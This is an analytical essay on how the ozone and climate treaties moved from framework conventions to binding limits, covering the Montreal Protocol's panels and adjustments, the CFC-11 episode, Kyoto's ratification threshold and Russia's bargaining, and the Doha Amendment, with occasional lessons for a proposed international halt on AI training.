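The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to WIPO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), a year after states had adopted the protocol. When talks on the protocol opened in December 1986, only seven states had ratified the convention. Its general duties bound no state during the negotiations, and its conference of the parties had never met. The framework was an obstacle in Montreal because the protocol could not enter into force until the convention did. UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) records the European Community's promise that all its members would ratify the convention as soon as possible so that the protocol could enter into force on time.

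Chukwumerije Okereke credits the convention with raising public awareness and creating a mechanism for cooperation on research. But much of that cooperation began before the convention. In 1984, American agencies, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and others launched an assessment by about 150 scientists, and UNEP's own scientific committee was already meeting.

The Vienna conference probably did more to bring about the Montreal Protocol than the convention it produced. Its resolution gave UNEP a mandate and a target date for a protocol, and negotiators could carry an existing draft into the next round. The convention helped by settling matters such as the secretariat, so negotiators did not have to reopen them in Montreal. States could have passed the same resolution without a framework, though perhaps fewer would have come to Vienna without a treaty to sign. For an AI halt, the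 ozone case supports holding an early conference that sets a date for the next one. It gives little support to the idea that a framework must be in force before states can agree on limits.

### Why it went quickly

Benedick calls science and scientists the indispensable element. In his account, governments acted on a theory before they had proof because researchers from many countries had agreed on a common body of data and worked closely with diplomats. Benedick led one of the delegations and has an interest in presenting the negotiators as farsighted, but the conclusive evidence did arrive after the signing, which supports his main point.

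Parson's 1993 study, as summarised by Monotonous Menagerie, also puts science at the centre, but finds that governments adopted innocuous measures where they lacked information. That fits the Vienna Convention, but it fits the original protocol less well, because a 50 percent cut was not innocuous. The study also lists public attention, American leadership from early 1986 and the treaty's assessment panels as factors. The panels cannot explain why the first agreement came so quickly, because the protocol created them. Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) begins with attempts at international action in the 1970s, which is a reason to distrust any explanation that starts in 1985.

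The two accounts differ on how much the ozone hole mattered. Goodman and Bogart's *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol* says the discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its talks with industry and foreign governments. Benedick gives it a much smaller part. The hole cannot explain the 1987 target date, because delegates had chosen it before the British paper appeared. But UNEP's deputy head mentioned the hole when he opened the December 1986 session, and Argentina's delegate worried about depletion so close to South America. The hole seems to have added urgency to a process already under way.

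The effect of American leadership is easier to trace. In December 1986 the United States asked for far deeper cuts than the Community did, and the final figure of 50 percent fell between the two positions. But the United States had also led the Toronto Group in 1985 and failed. By 1987 it had the backing of its industry and a proposal that covered all uses, not just aerosols.

About 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the European Commission pointed out that governments could monitor them far more easily than many thousands of users. But having so few producers also made their opposition effective. Company executives sat on European delegations, and the American team came across an official European Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem. Governments might likewise find the few companies able to train the largest AI systems easy to monitor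 but hard to overrule.

Substitutes were only partly available. In 1983 aerosols still accounted for about a third of the main producers' sales of the two leading CFCs, and several countries had shown that sprays could be made without CFCs. Replacing those sprays could have covered most or all of a 20 percent cut, but the 50 percent cut was harder. Benedick says the targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and that the treaty made research into alternatives profitable. Within four months of the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair in Washington for substitutes. Chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements to their old customers. An AI developer under a halt could keep selling its existing systems, but would have no obvious substitute for new ones.

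The economist Scott Barrett puts less weight on knowledge and more on incentives. His *Environment and Statecraft* starts from the premise that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to make cooperation serve those interests. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) credits Montreal's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. His account explains little about how governments reached agreement by 1987, and the original text left the procedures for dealing with violations to the parties' first meeting. It does help explain why governments ratified so quickly afterwards. By late 1988 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union had all ratified, and any country still outside when the import ban began would lose those markets for its CFCs.

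## Scientific panels and the tightening of ozone controls, 1989 to the present

The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by July 1998. Governments later agreed that these countries had to end nearly all use by January 1996. They made this change through a procedure that lets them tighten existing limits on the basis of expert reports, without negotiating a new treaty. An AI halt would need a similar procedure if the right limit on training kept changing.

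### Article 6 and the assessment panels

Article 6 of the original text, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities in 1988, requires the parties to assess the protocol's controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They must convene panels of experts at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report.

UNEP started organising the panels in 1988, before the protocol had entered into force, according to the official history *Assessment Panels*. The parties approved four panels at their first meeting, in 1989, to cover science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They later merged the last two.

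- The scientific panel reports on the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Ozone Secretariat, the UNEP office that serves the ozone treaties, says that the panel consists of hundreds of scientists, and that its co-chairs bring emerging problems to the parties' meetings. The co-chairs of the latest assessment come from the University of York, the University of Rwanda and two American agencies, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). NOAA, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, is one of the two.
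- The environmental-effects panel studies what extra ultraviolet radiation does to people, crops and ecosystems. Its first terms of reference, published by the Ozone Secretariat, called for internationally recognised experts in those fields.
- The technology and economic panel examines which substitutes work, how much they cost and how soon companies could adopt them. Many of its members have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals.

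The panels have little power to make recommendations. In 1989 the parties gave the job of drafting them to a working group of governments, which combined the four panels' reports. Under its current terms, also from the Ozone Secretariat, the technology panel can make technical recommendations when the parties ask for them, as they do, for example, when a government wants an exemption for a use that it considers essential. The panel "does not recommend policy", and it may not judge how well a country's national plan is working. But it can report that a substitute is available and affordable, which comes close to advising governments to require it.

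Assessments are slow. Under the 2026 timetable published by NOAA, authors could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. Reviewers met in Geneva in July, and the full report is due on 31 December. Governments will consider it in 2027. If they agreed on tighter limits at the end of that year, the limits would probably become law in mid-2028, two years after the newest research in the report.

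### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment, one of two ways the parties can change the controls, changes the limits on chemicals that the protocol already lists. Any proposal must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. They must try to reach consensus, but can vote if they fail. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the United Nations formally notifies the parties.

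An amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it, is necessary to add a chemical or a new kind of duty.

Under the original voting rule, an adjustment needed support from two-thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. A few large consumers could therefore block any change, while developing countries' votes counted for less because they used little. The 1990 amendment, reproduced in the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), replaced the consumption test with two majorities, one among developing-country parties and one among the rest.

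If 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing countries, an adjustment now needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. Twenty industrialised countries could block it, however little they consumed, but the largest consumer could not block it alone.

Governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have never used this rule. The possibility of a vote may still have made holding out less attractive. A party that lost a vote could leave the protocol on a year's notice, once it had been subject to the first CFC limit for four years.

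The original text also said that a decision to add a chemical would take effect once two-thirds of the parties voting accepted it, although the same article referred to the convention's amendment procedure, which requires ratification. The London Amendment deleted the voting clause. Governments would let a majority tighten limits they had already accepted, but kept control over which chemicals were covered.

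The parties often used both routes at the same meeting, which gives a fair comparison of their speed.

| Meeting | Adopted | Adjustments in force | Amendment in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 29 June 1990 | March 1991 (8 months) | August 1992 (2 years 1 month) |
| Copenhagen | 25 November 1992 | September 1993 (10 months) | June 1994 (1 year 7 months) |
| Vienna | 7 December 1995 | August 1996 (8 months) | None |
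| Montreal | 17 September 1997 | June 1998 (9 months) | November 1999 (2 years 2 months) |
| Beijing | 3 December 1999 | July 2000 (8 months) | February 2002 (2 years 3 months) |
| Montreal | 21 September 2007 | May 2008 (8 months) | None |
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | None | January 2019 (2 years 3 months) |
| Quito | 9 November 2018 | June 2019 (7 months) | None |

Adjustments took effect more than six months after the vote because the six-month period starts with the notice. The parties adopted the Vienna adjustments on 7 December 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gave 5 August 1996 as the date they took effect, so the notice went out about two months after the meeting.

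The difference between the routes is also larger than the table shows. An adjustment applies to all parties on the same day, while an amendment can enter into force with as few as twenty ratifications. The London Amendment could have taken effect on 1 January 1992, but it did not have twenty ratifications until several months later. In November 2025, nine years after governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, 169 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Each of the four earlier amendments had 197 ratifications.

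Trade rules helped to increase the number of states that accepted the amendments. Under the London Amendment, a state that had not accepted the limits on a chemical counted as a non-party for trade in that chemical. A state could therefore belong to the protocol and still lose access to a market because it had not accepted an amendment.

### What the amendments added

The London Amendment added ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride (used to make CFCs) and the solvent methyl chloroform. It also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. In Copenhagen governments added the pesticide methyl bromide and hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using to replace CFCs. The Montreal Amendment of 1997 required countries to license imports and exports, and the Beijing Amendment added one more chemical and extended the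 HCFC controls.

The Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), followed almost seventeen years later. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and companies had adopted them largely because the protocol restricted the alternatives. Island states first proposed controlling them in 2009. By 2016 governments were considering four rival texts, which the Ozone Secretariat combined article by article in its *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016).

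Once an amendment has listed a chemical, the parties can tighten its limits by adjustment. The London Amendment gave industrialised countries until 2005 to stop using methyl chloroform and asked the parties to review that date in 1992. They did so in Copenhagen, three months after the amendment entered into force, and moved the deadline to 1996. They also moved the deadline for the main CFCs to 1996, from the 2000 date they had set in London. The protocol's current text, the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), still allows exceptions for uses the parties agree are essential.

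### The 2007 decision on HCFCs

HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs, so governments had allowed them as a temporary replacement. By the mid-2000s, their use was growing rapidly in developing countries, and the protocol did not limit that growth until 2016.

The scientific panel's 2006 assessment estimated that ozone-depleting gases over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2049, five years later than the previous assessment had projected, partly because expected emissions of HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, were higher. In November 2006 the parties asked the technology panel to study further measures, with a focus on HCFCs. Proposals to change the schedule at the September 2007 meeting were due by mid-March, and several governments submitted them.

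The older limits for industrialised countries appear in a version of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) from before the decision. Percentages in the table are shares of each country's baseline.

| Limit on HCFC consumption | Before the adjustment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialised countries, 2010 | 35 percent | 25 percent |
| Industrialised countries, 2020 | 0.5 percent, for servicing old equipment | Zero, with the same allowance for servicing |
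| Developing countries, freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries, first cut | None before the phase-out | 10 percent in 2015 |
| Developing countries, phase-out | 2040 | 2030, with an average of 2.5 percent for servicing until 2040 |

The adjustment changed little for industrialised countries after 2010. Developing countries accepted most of the new restrictions, and in return industrialised countries promised stable and sufficient funding through the Multilateral Fund. HCFCs are also greenhouse gases, so some governments supported the change mainly to protect the climate. The panel's finding was therefore one of several reasons for the decision.

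The adjustment entered into force on 14 May 2008. The first limit it changed took effect on 1 January 2010, about three years and four months after the scientific panel released its summary. Developing countries did not have to freeze their consumption until 2013. The revision was fairly quick by the standards of treaty law, and most of the time was spent giving industry notice.

### Whether the reports trigger revisions

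No finding by the panels changes a limit automatically, so they are not strictly the trigger for tighter controls, though people sometimes describe them that way. Under the protocol, the parties "may decide" on adjustments based on the assessments. If they decide nothing, the existing limits stay in place.

A weaker claim is that governments usually act after a report. The scientific panel has completed ten full assessments.

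| Scientific assessment | Change to the controls within about two years |
|---|---|
| 1989 | London, 1990 |
| 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
| 1994 | Vienna, 1995 |
| 1998 | Beijing, 1999 |
| 2002 | None |
| 2006 | Montreal, 2007 |
| 2010 | None |
| 2014 | Kigali, 2016 (HFCs only) |
| 2018 | Quito, 2018 (a small relaxation for HCFCs) |
| 2022 | None |

The first four assessments fit the claim well, but governments had scheduled the reports to come out before they reviewed the controls, which explains some of the match. The 1997 meeting in Montreal tightened controls three years after the last scientific assessment, and the 2018 relaxation, which allowed some minor uses of HCFCs, was not prompted by alarming findings. The gaps after 1999 are also hard to interpret because the parties had by then set end dates for most of the chemicals. Even if a report confirmed that ozone was still thin, they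 had little left to tighten.

The more informative cases are problems that the panels reported and the parties could still have controlled. One is emissions from feedstocks, chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The original protocol counted feedstocks as production, and the London Amendment exempted them. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 percent of the amount produced would escape. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment found that feedstock emissions were larger than expected. The parties adopted a decision on minimising these emissions in 2024 but postponed a further decision in 2025, and the exemption remains.

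The 2022 assessment, as summarised by NOAA, lists rising nitrous oxide among its heightened concerns for ozone this century, but the Montreal Protocol does not control the gas. Much of it comes from fertilised soil, so a limit would affect farmers worldwide, and governments have no substitute to offer them.

Governments seem to act on a report when companies have a workable substitute and someone will pay for the change. Parson's 2003 history of the ozone regime gives the technology panel much of the credit for the later revisions, because it brought industry experts into judging what was feasible. That explanation fits the record better than the idea that worrying science is enough. This is discouraging for an AI halt, because the panel's most useful contribution was to show that industry could stop using a chemical and carry on with its business.

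### The unexpected CFC-11

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012. Every party had been due to end production, with narrow exceptions, by 2010, and countries were reporting almost no production.

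The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that July that Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The parties met in Quito in November and asked the scientific and technology panels to investigate. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not locate the rest because too few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

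China inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes in a single year, and by 2019 they were roughly back to their level before the increase.

The production was already illegal, so instead of adjusting the controls, the parties had to find out who was responsible and put pressure on one government. Emissions fell within about a year after scientists published the discrepancy, but it had taken more than five years to come to light. Scientists could detect it only because CFC-11 stays in the atmosphere, where anyone with the right instruments can measure it. A secret training run would leave no comparable trace, so states would have to build their own means of checking.

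### The regime in 2026

A similar discrepancy has lasted much longer. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product of making HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable. In 2025 the panels reported that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded the reported and estimated total by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes a year. The technology panel had found no new industry or source to explain the difference. Some delegates asked what the parties would gain by requesting yet another update.

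At their latest meeting, held in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026, the parties encouraged voluntary sharing of data on HFC-23 and asked the scientific panel for further analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They agreed that the world needs more monitoring stations, particularly in the Global South, but adopted no decision because they could not settle the arrangements for countries that might host them. They also failed to agree on proposals to improve licensing and combat illegal trade. They approved $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it carried over from unspent money.

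The main controls are working, and countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 estimates quoted in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). The HFC controls have also begun to work. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

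## From the climate convention to the Kyoto Protocol, 1992 to 2005

Governments took the same two steps on climate as they had on ozone, but needed 15 years and 7 months to get from a framework convention to a binding limit, compared with 4 years and 3 months for ozone. States adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. The protocol did not enter into force until February 2005, and for the two years before that, Russia alone could decide whether it would.

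### The convention and the Berlin Mandate

The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990 to prepare a convention for the Rio de Janeiro summit of June 1992. More than 140 states took part, and they finished in under seventeen months, according to Boisson de Chazournes's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. They finished that quickly partly because they left out binding cuts. Most rich countries favoured an agreement to reduce emissions, though they disagreed on how much. The United States would not accept any obligation to reduce its own. Developing countries insisted that the treaty should not hold back their growth. The convention ended up with the "aim" of returning emissions to 1990 levels, which applied only to the industrialised countries listed in its Annex I, including Russia and other former communist states.

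The convention needed ratification by any fifty states to enter into force. It did so on 21 March 1994 (United Nations, 1992), ninety days after the fiftieth state ratified and a little over 22 months after adoption. Governments had little reason to hold out because the text required no emissions cuts.

Boisson de Chazournes notes that governments already knew in 1992 that these commitments would not be enough. The first conference of the parties, held in Berlin in the spring of 1995, concluded that the aim was "not adequate" and ordered negotiations on a protocol or another legal instrument. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its First Session* (1995) contains the decision, known as the Berlin Mandate. Negotiators were to set numerical limits for Annex I countries, with target dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and to finish in 1997. They were not to add commitments for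 developing countries, which had caused a smaller share of past emissions and still emitted little per person. Sweden's chief negotiator, who chaired the working group on the mandate, recalls in ecbi's *Process and Substance* that the group met practically every day of the conference. The parties adopted the mandate in the early hours of 7 April, the last day.

The climate framework contributed more to its protocol than the ozone framework had, because it was already in force and its conference could start negotiations and set a deadline at its first session. Small island states had submitted a draft protocol under Article 17 before that session. But the exemption for developing countries, which made the negotiating mandate possible, later became the main American objection to the protocol.

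### Kyoto and the four intervals

The negotiating group held eight sessions between August 1995 and November 1997 and sent a text to Kyoto with many points still open, according to the UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Delegations from 158 parties attended the conference, which opened on 1 December. IISD's *Report of the Third Conference of the Parties* (1997) describes a final session that began on the evening of 10 December and ran into the next day, when the parties adopted the protocol.

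Annex I countries as a group promised to cut their emissions of six greenhouse gases to at least 5 percent below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012, the first commitment period. The European Community accepted an individual target of 8 percent below 1990 levels, the United States 7 percent and Japan 6 percent. Russia and Ukraine had only to stay at their 1990 levels, and Australia could emit 8 percent more. Each target gave a country an allowance for the whole five years, and it could sell any unused part to another Annex I country.

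| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Framework adoption to protocol adoption | 9 May 1992 to 11 December 1997 | 5 years 7 months |
| Protocol adoption to entry into force | 11 December 1997 to 16 February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Entry into force to first binding limit | 16 February 2005 to 1 January 2008 | 2 years 10 months |
| Total | 9 May 1992 to 1 January 2008 | 15 years 7 months |

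Governments spent less than half of the time between the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol negotiating the protocol. Almost three years passed between the adoption of the convention and the Berlin Mandate, which started the talks. The talks then took two years and eight months, about as long as it took to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol.

The second interval was the longest, but it did not postpone the first limits, because negotiators had written the years 2008 to 2012 into the text. The limits would have begun in 2008 even if every government had ratified in 1998. The delay left governments and companies unsure for seven years whether there would be any limits, and it gave them less time to prepare once they knew the treaty was law.

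### The American refusal

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Democrat Robert Byrd and Republican Chuck Hagel (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*, 1997). The resolution declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that set new limits for industrialised countries unless it also set limits for developing countries in the same period, or any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The measure was non-binding and had 65 sponsors, according to a newspaper article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997) on the day of the vote.

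The resolution had no legal force, but it suggested that the Senate was unlikely to give a two-thirds majority to a protocol without limits for developing countries. The senators' demand also contradicted the Berlin Mandate, which the conference of the parties, including the United States, had adopted two years earlier. American negotiators in Kyoto could not satisfy both the mandate and the Senate, and they accepted a text with no new limits for developing countries.

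President Clinton's administration signed the protocol on 12 November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. President George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. Bush objected that the protocol exempted countries such as China and India and would damage the American economy, the same two complaints the Senate had made in advance. Australia also declined to ratify at first, but did so in December 2007.

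### The double threshold

Under Article 25, the protocol would take effect ninety days after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including Annex I countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. UNFCCC (1997), the official record of the Kyoto decisions, lists each country's share. The largest were the United States with 36.1 percent, Russia with 17.4, Japan with 8.5 and Germany with 7.4. Australia had 2.1 percent.

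At first, no country could block the protocol alone. If only the United States stayed out, the other countries still had 63.9 percent. With Australia outside as well, they had at most 61.8 percent, 6.8 points more than they needed. Russia, Japan and Germany could then each prevent entry into force, because each had a share larger than 6.8 percent. Japan and Germany gave up this power by ratifying in 2002. Without Russia, the remaining countries could reach only 44.4 percent.

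Adding up these shares by ratification date, as listed in the United Nations treaty register, shows how far apart the two conditions were met.

| Date | Ratifications | Share of 1990 Annex I emissions so far |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland becomes the 55th party | 2.5 percent |
| 4 June 2002 | Norway, Slovakia, the 15 members of the European Union and Japan have joined | 36.0 percent |
| 19 December 2002 | Poland, Canada, New Zealand and four smaller emitters have joined | 44.1 percent |
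| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4 percent |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8 percent |

States met the first condition in May 2002 and the second in November 2004. The first was easy to meet because most early parties were developing countries with no emissions limits. Of the first 55 parties, only the Czech Republic, Romania and Iceland had any share of the emissions that counted toward the second condition.

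The shares came from reports that countries had submitted by the day they adopted the protocol. Ukraine, a large emitter in Annex I, had not yet reported, so its ratification in April 2004 added a party but no emissions to the count. The choice of 1990 also helped Russia, because the threshold counted its emissions from before the Soviet Union broke up and its industry shrank dramatically.

### How Russia used its position

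The same industrial collapse gave Russia a large surplus of allowances. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) estimates that Russia's emissions fell by 30 percent between 1990 and 2000, while its target let it return to the 1990 level. For carbon dioxide alone, that gap was about 700 million tonnes a year, roughly ten times the cut from 1990 levels that Japan had promised. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because a country that bought it could emit more without anyone else making a new reduction.

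The American withdrawal strengthened Russia's bargaining position but made its surplus allowances less valuable, since the United States would probably have been the biggest buyer. Estimates from 2001 put Russia's possible income from selling them at $4 billion to $35 billion a year. By 2004 one consultancy expected $150 million to $2 billion.

Russia obtained its first concession, on forests, in 2001. The protocol's detailed rules let countries claim credit for carbon absorbed by managed forests, up to a national cap. In July negotiators set Russia's cap at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. In November, at a conference in Marrakesh, they raised it to 33 million, equal to about 5 percent of Russia's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Russia already had more allowances than it needed, so the main effect was to give it more to sell.

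Russia then spent three years sending contradictory signals. In October 2001 it and the European Community announced they would work together towards early ratification. Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov told the Johannesburg summit in September 2002 that ratification would happen very soon, but a deputy economics minister warned there that Russia lacked an economic reason to ratify. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya, in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, also describe a climate conference that Russia hosted in Moscow in September 2003. President Vladimir Putin opened it without giving a date for ratification, and joked that in a warmer climate Russians would spend less on fur coats.

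### The dispute inside Russia

Two of the protocol's opponents had direct access to Putin. Yuri Izrael, a leading climatologist, questioned whether people were causing much of the warming and oversaw an Academy of Sciences report that found the protocol scientifically unsound. More than 250 members of the academy signed a petition taking the opposite view. Andrei Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, argued that the protocol would condemn Russia to poverty and later compared it to Auschwitz.

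Illarionov's economic case depended on the claim that each percentage point of growth would raise carbon dioxide emissions by 2 percent. If so, Russia would soon use up its surplus and have to buy allowances. But its economy had grown by about 30 percent between 1998 and 2003, which by his ratio should have raised emissions by about 60 percent. Russia's own inventory showed a rise of only 11 percent between 1999 and 2004. Economists at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group that supported ratification, calculated that even if the economy doubled by 2012, Russia would use only 86 percent of its allowance.

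The gas company Gazprom and the national electricity company supported ratification, while the oil company Yukos and the metals producer Norilsk Nickel opposed it. Most of the public had no opinion. In a 2003 survey arranged by Greenpeace, which concentrated on remote cities and towns, about 81 percent of respondents had never heard of the protocol. Putin could settle the matter alone because parliament was compliant and he had no third term to campaign for.

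### The World Trade Organization and the question of a bargain

By 2004, Russia had been seeking to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) for eleven years and still needed the European Union's agreement. The main obstacle was natural gas, which Russia sold at home for far less than it charged abroad. In April 2004, Aslund (2004) suggested in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment that ratifying Kyoto could secure an agreement, and named the summit on 21 May as the time to conclude it.

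At that summit, the European Union agreed to support Russian membership of the WTO. "The European Union has met us halfway in negotiations on the WTO," Putin told reporters, according to the environmental organisation Bellona. He said this had improved his attitude to ratification and promised to speed up the process. The cabinet approved ratification in September, and the lower house of parliament voted for it by 334 to 73 on 22 October. Putin signed the law on 4 November, and Russia deposited its ratification with the United Nations on 18 November. The protocol entered into force ninety days later.

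There is good evidence, including Putin's own words, that Russia linked ratifying Kyoto to joining the WTO. The day before the summit, Russia's envoy to the European Union said that ratification depended on Russia's interests being met elsewhere, and gave the WTO as an example. In January 2004 the European commissioner Günter Verheugen told a committee of the German parliament that Russia seemed to want a political package in which ratifying Kyoto would ease the terms for joining the WTO.

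An explicit exchange is harder to establish. Neither side formally acknowledged one, and Putin denied that there was a formal bargain. The most specific account comes from Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, who told Henry and Sundstrom that the group had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if Europe stopped demanding that it raise domestic gas prices to world levels. His account needs some caution because it comes from one interview, and his organisation had campaigned for ratification.

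It is also uncertain whether Putin delayed on purpose. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think Russia's hostility was very likely a tactic to win concessions, but they rely on Verheugen, who spoke for the other side in the negotiations. Illarionov kept attacking the protocol after Russia had ratified it, which suggests his opposition was genuine, though Putin may still have found it useful. Henry and Sundstrom, who interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington, conclude that Putin wanted both concessions and reassurance about the economic risks. They also think Russia's reputation in Europe mattered, which would help explain why Putin went ahead with ratification after the European Union had already agreed to the trade terms.

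### What the threshold protected and what it cost

A government that limits its own industry before others do may give competitors abroad an advantage. A weighted threshold lets it ratify without that risk, because its obligations begin only when enough other states have joined. Japan, for example, ratified in June 2002 but would have had no obligations under the protocol if Russia had refused to join. A higher threshold protects early ratifiers better but also makes it easier for one large state to block the treaty.

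The ratification dates allow a rough test of other thresholds, assuming that governments would have ratified on the same days.

| Rule for entry into force | Date met |
|---|---|
| 55 parties, with no share of emissions | 23 May 2002 |
| 55 parties and 40 percent | 13 December 2002 |
| 55 parties and 55 percent (the actual rule) | 18 November 2004 |
| 55 parties and two-thirds | Never without the United States |

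A two-thirds share, which the Montreal Protocol required, would have given the United States a veto from the start. A 40 percent share would have brought the Kyoto Protocol into force almost two years earlier and left Russia without bargaining power. But the assumption that countries would have ratified on the same dates is weakest for the 40 percent share, because European governments and Japan might have hesitated to ratify if the protocol could have bound them without either the United States or Russia.

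The actual rule gave ratifying states only modest protection. Their largest industrial competitor stayed out anyway, and the threshold ignored developing countries' emissions. Russia's ratification brought the treaty into force without requiring Russia to cut anything, and it added many surplus allowances that other states could buy instead of reducing their own emissions. The rule counted each state's 1990 emissions, which by 2004 were a poor guide to how much that state would have to give up.

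For an AI halt, a threshold weighted by computing power would involve the same choice, with less room for delay. Kyoto's parties could wait for Russia without postponing the first emissions limits, because those limits did not start until 2008. If states needed a halt immediately, AI development would continue for as long as the last large state held out.

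## The Doha Amendment and the Paris Agreement, 2012 to 2026

The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only for 2008 to 2012. The treaty had no end date, but limits for later years needed an amendment. Governments adopted one in Doha in December 2012, but it did not enter into force until the last day of the period it covered. They adopted the Paris Agreement three years after Doha, and it entered into force in less than eleven months.

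### A delay that officials foresaw

An amendment to the Kyoto Protocol enters into force ninety days after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it. The UNFCCC secretariat's note *Legal considerations relating to a possible gap* (2010) calculated that 143 of the 190 parties would have to accept new limits by 3 October 2012 for the limits to begin on time.

The note also covered quicker procedures from other treaties. An amendment could bind every party that did not object within a set period, or the parties could copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure. But governments could introduce either procedure only by amending Kyoto under the existing rule, which would take too long, and the new procedure would then apply only to the states that had accepted it.

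Negotiators had spent almost seven years on the new limits before the Doha conference. They adopted the amendment there on 8 December 2012, two months after the date the secretariat had calculated and 24 days before the new period was due to begin.

### What the amendment contained

The amendment, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), set emissions limits for 37 states and the European Union for 2013 to 2020. The Union and its members had to stay 20 percent below their base year, normally 1990. Norway's limit was 16 percent below 1990 and Australia's only 0.5 percent. Together the participating countries aimed for an 18 percent cut, according to IISD. Chee (2012) reports in *Kyoto Protocol second commitment period still mired in differences* that Nauru, speaking for small island states, complained that most of the proposed targets came from pledges countries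 had first made in 2009. Governments had therefore largely chosen their own limits.

Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the protocol without taking a new target, Canada's withdrawal took effect a week after the conference, and the United States had never joined. The United States, Russia and Japan accounted for 62 percent of the 1990 emissions that counted towards Kyoto's original threshold.

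### Eight years to 144 acceptances

Eleven months after Doha, only Barbados, Mauritius and the United Arab Emirates had accepted the amendment, according to UNFCCC's *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2013). Kyoto had 192 parties by then, so 144 had to accept. Jamaica accepted on 1 October 2020, and Nigeria became the 144th on 2 October. If Nigeria had waited one more day, the amendment would have entered into force after the period it covered had ended. Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020) reports that the confirmation came hours before the deadline.

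The rule counted every party equally, regardless of its emissions or whether it had a target. Even if all 37 states with targets had accepted at once, 107 states without targets would still have had to accept.

Developing countries had little reason to hurry to ratify the Doha Amendment. The Doha decision let them go on hosting projects that earned emission credits, whether or not the amendment was in force. Governments had also agreed in 2011 to negotiate a new agreement that would apply from 2020, so the amendment was a stopgap.

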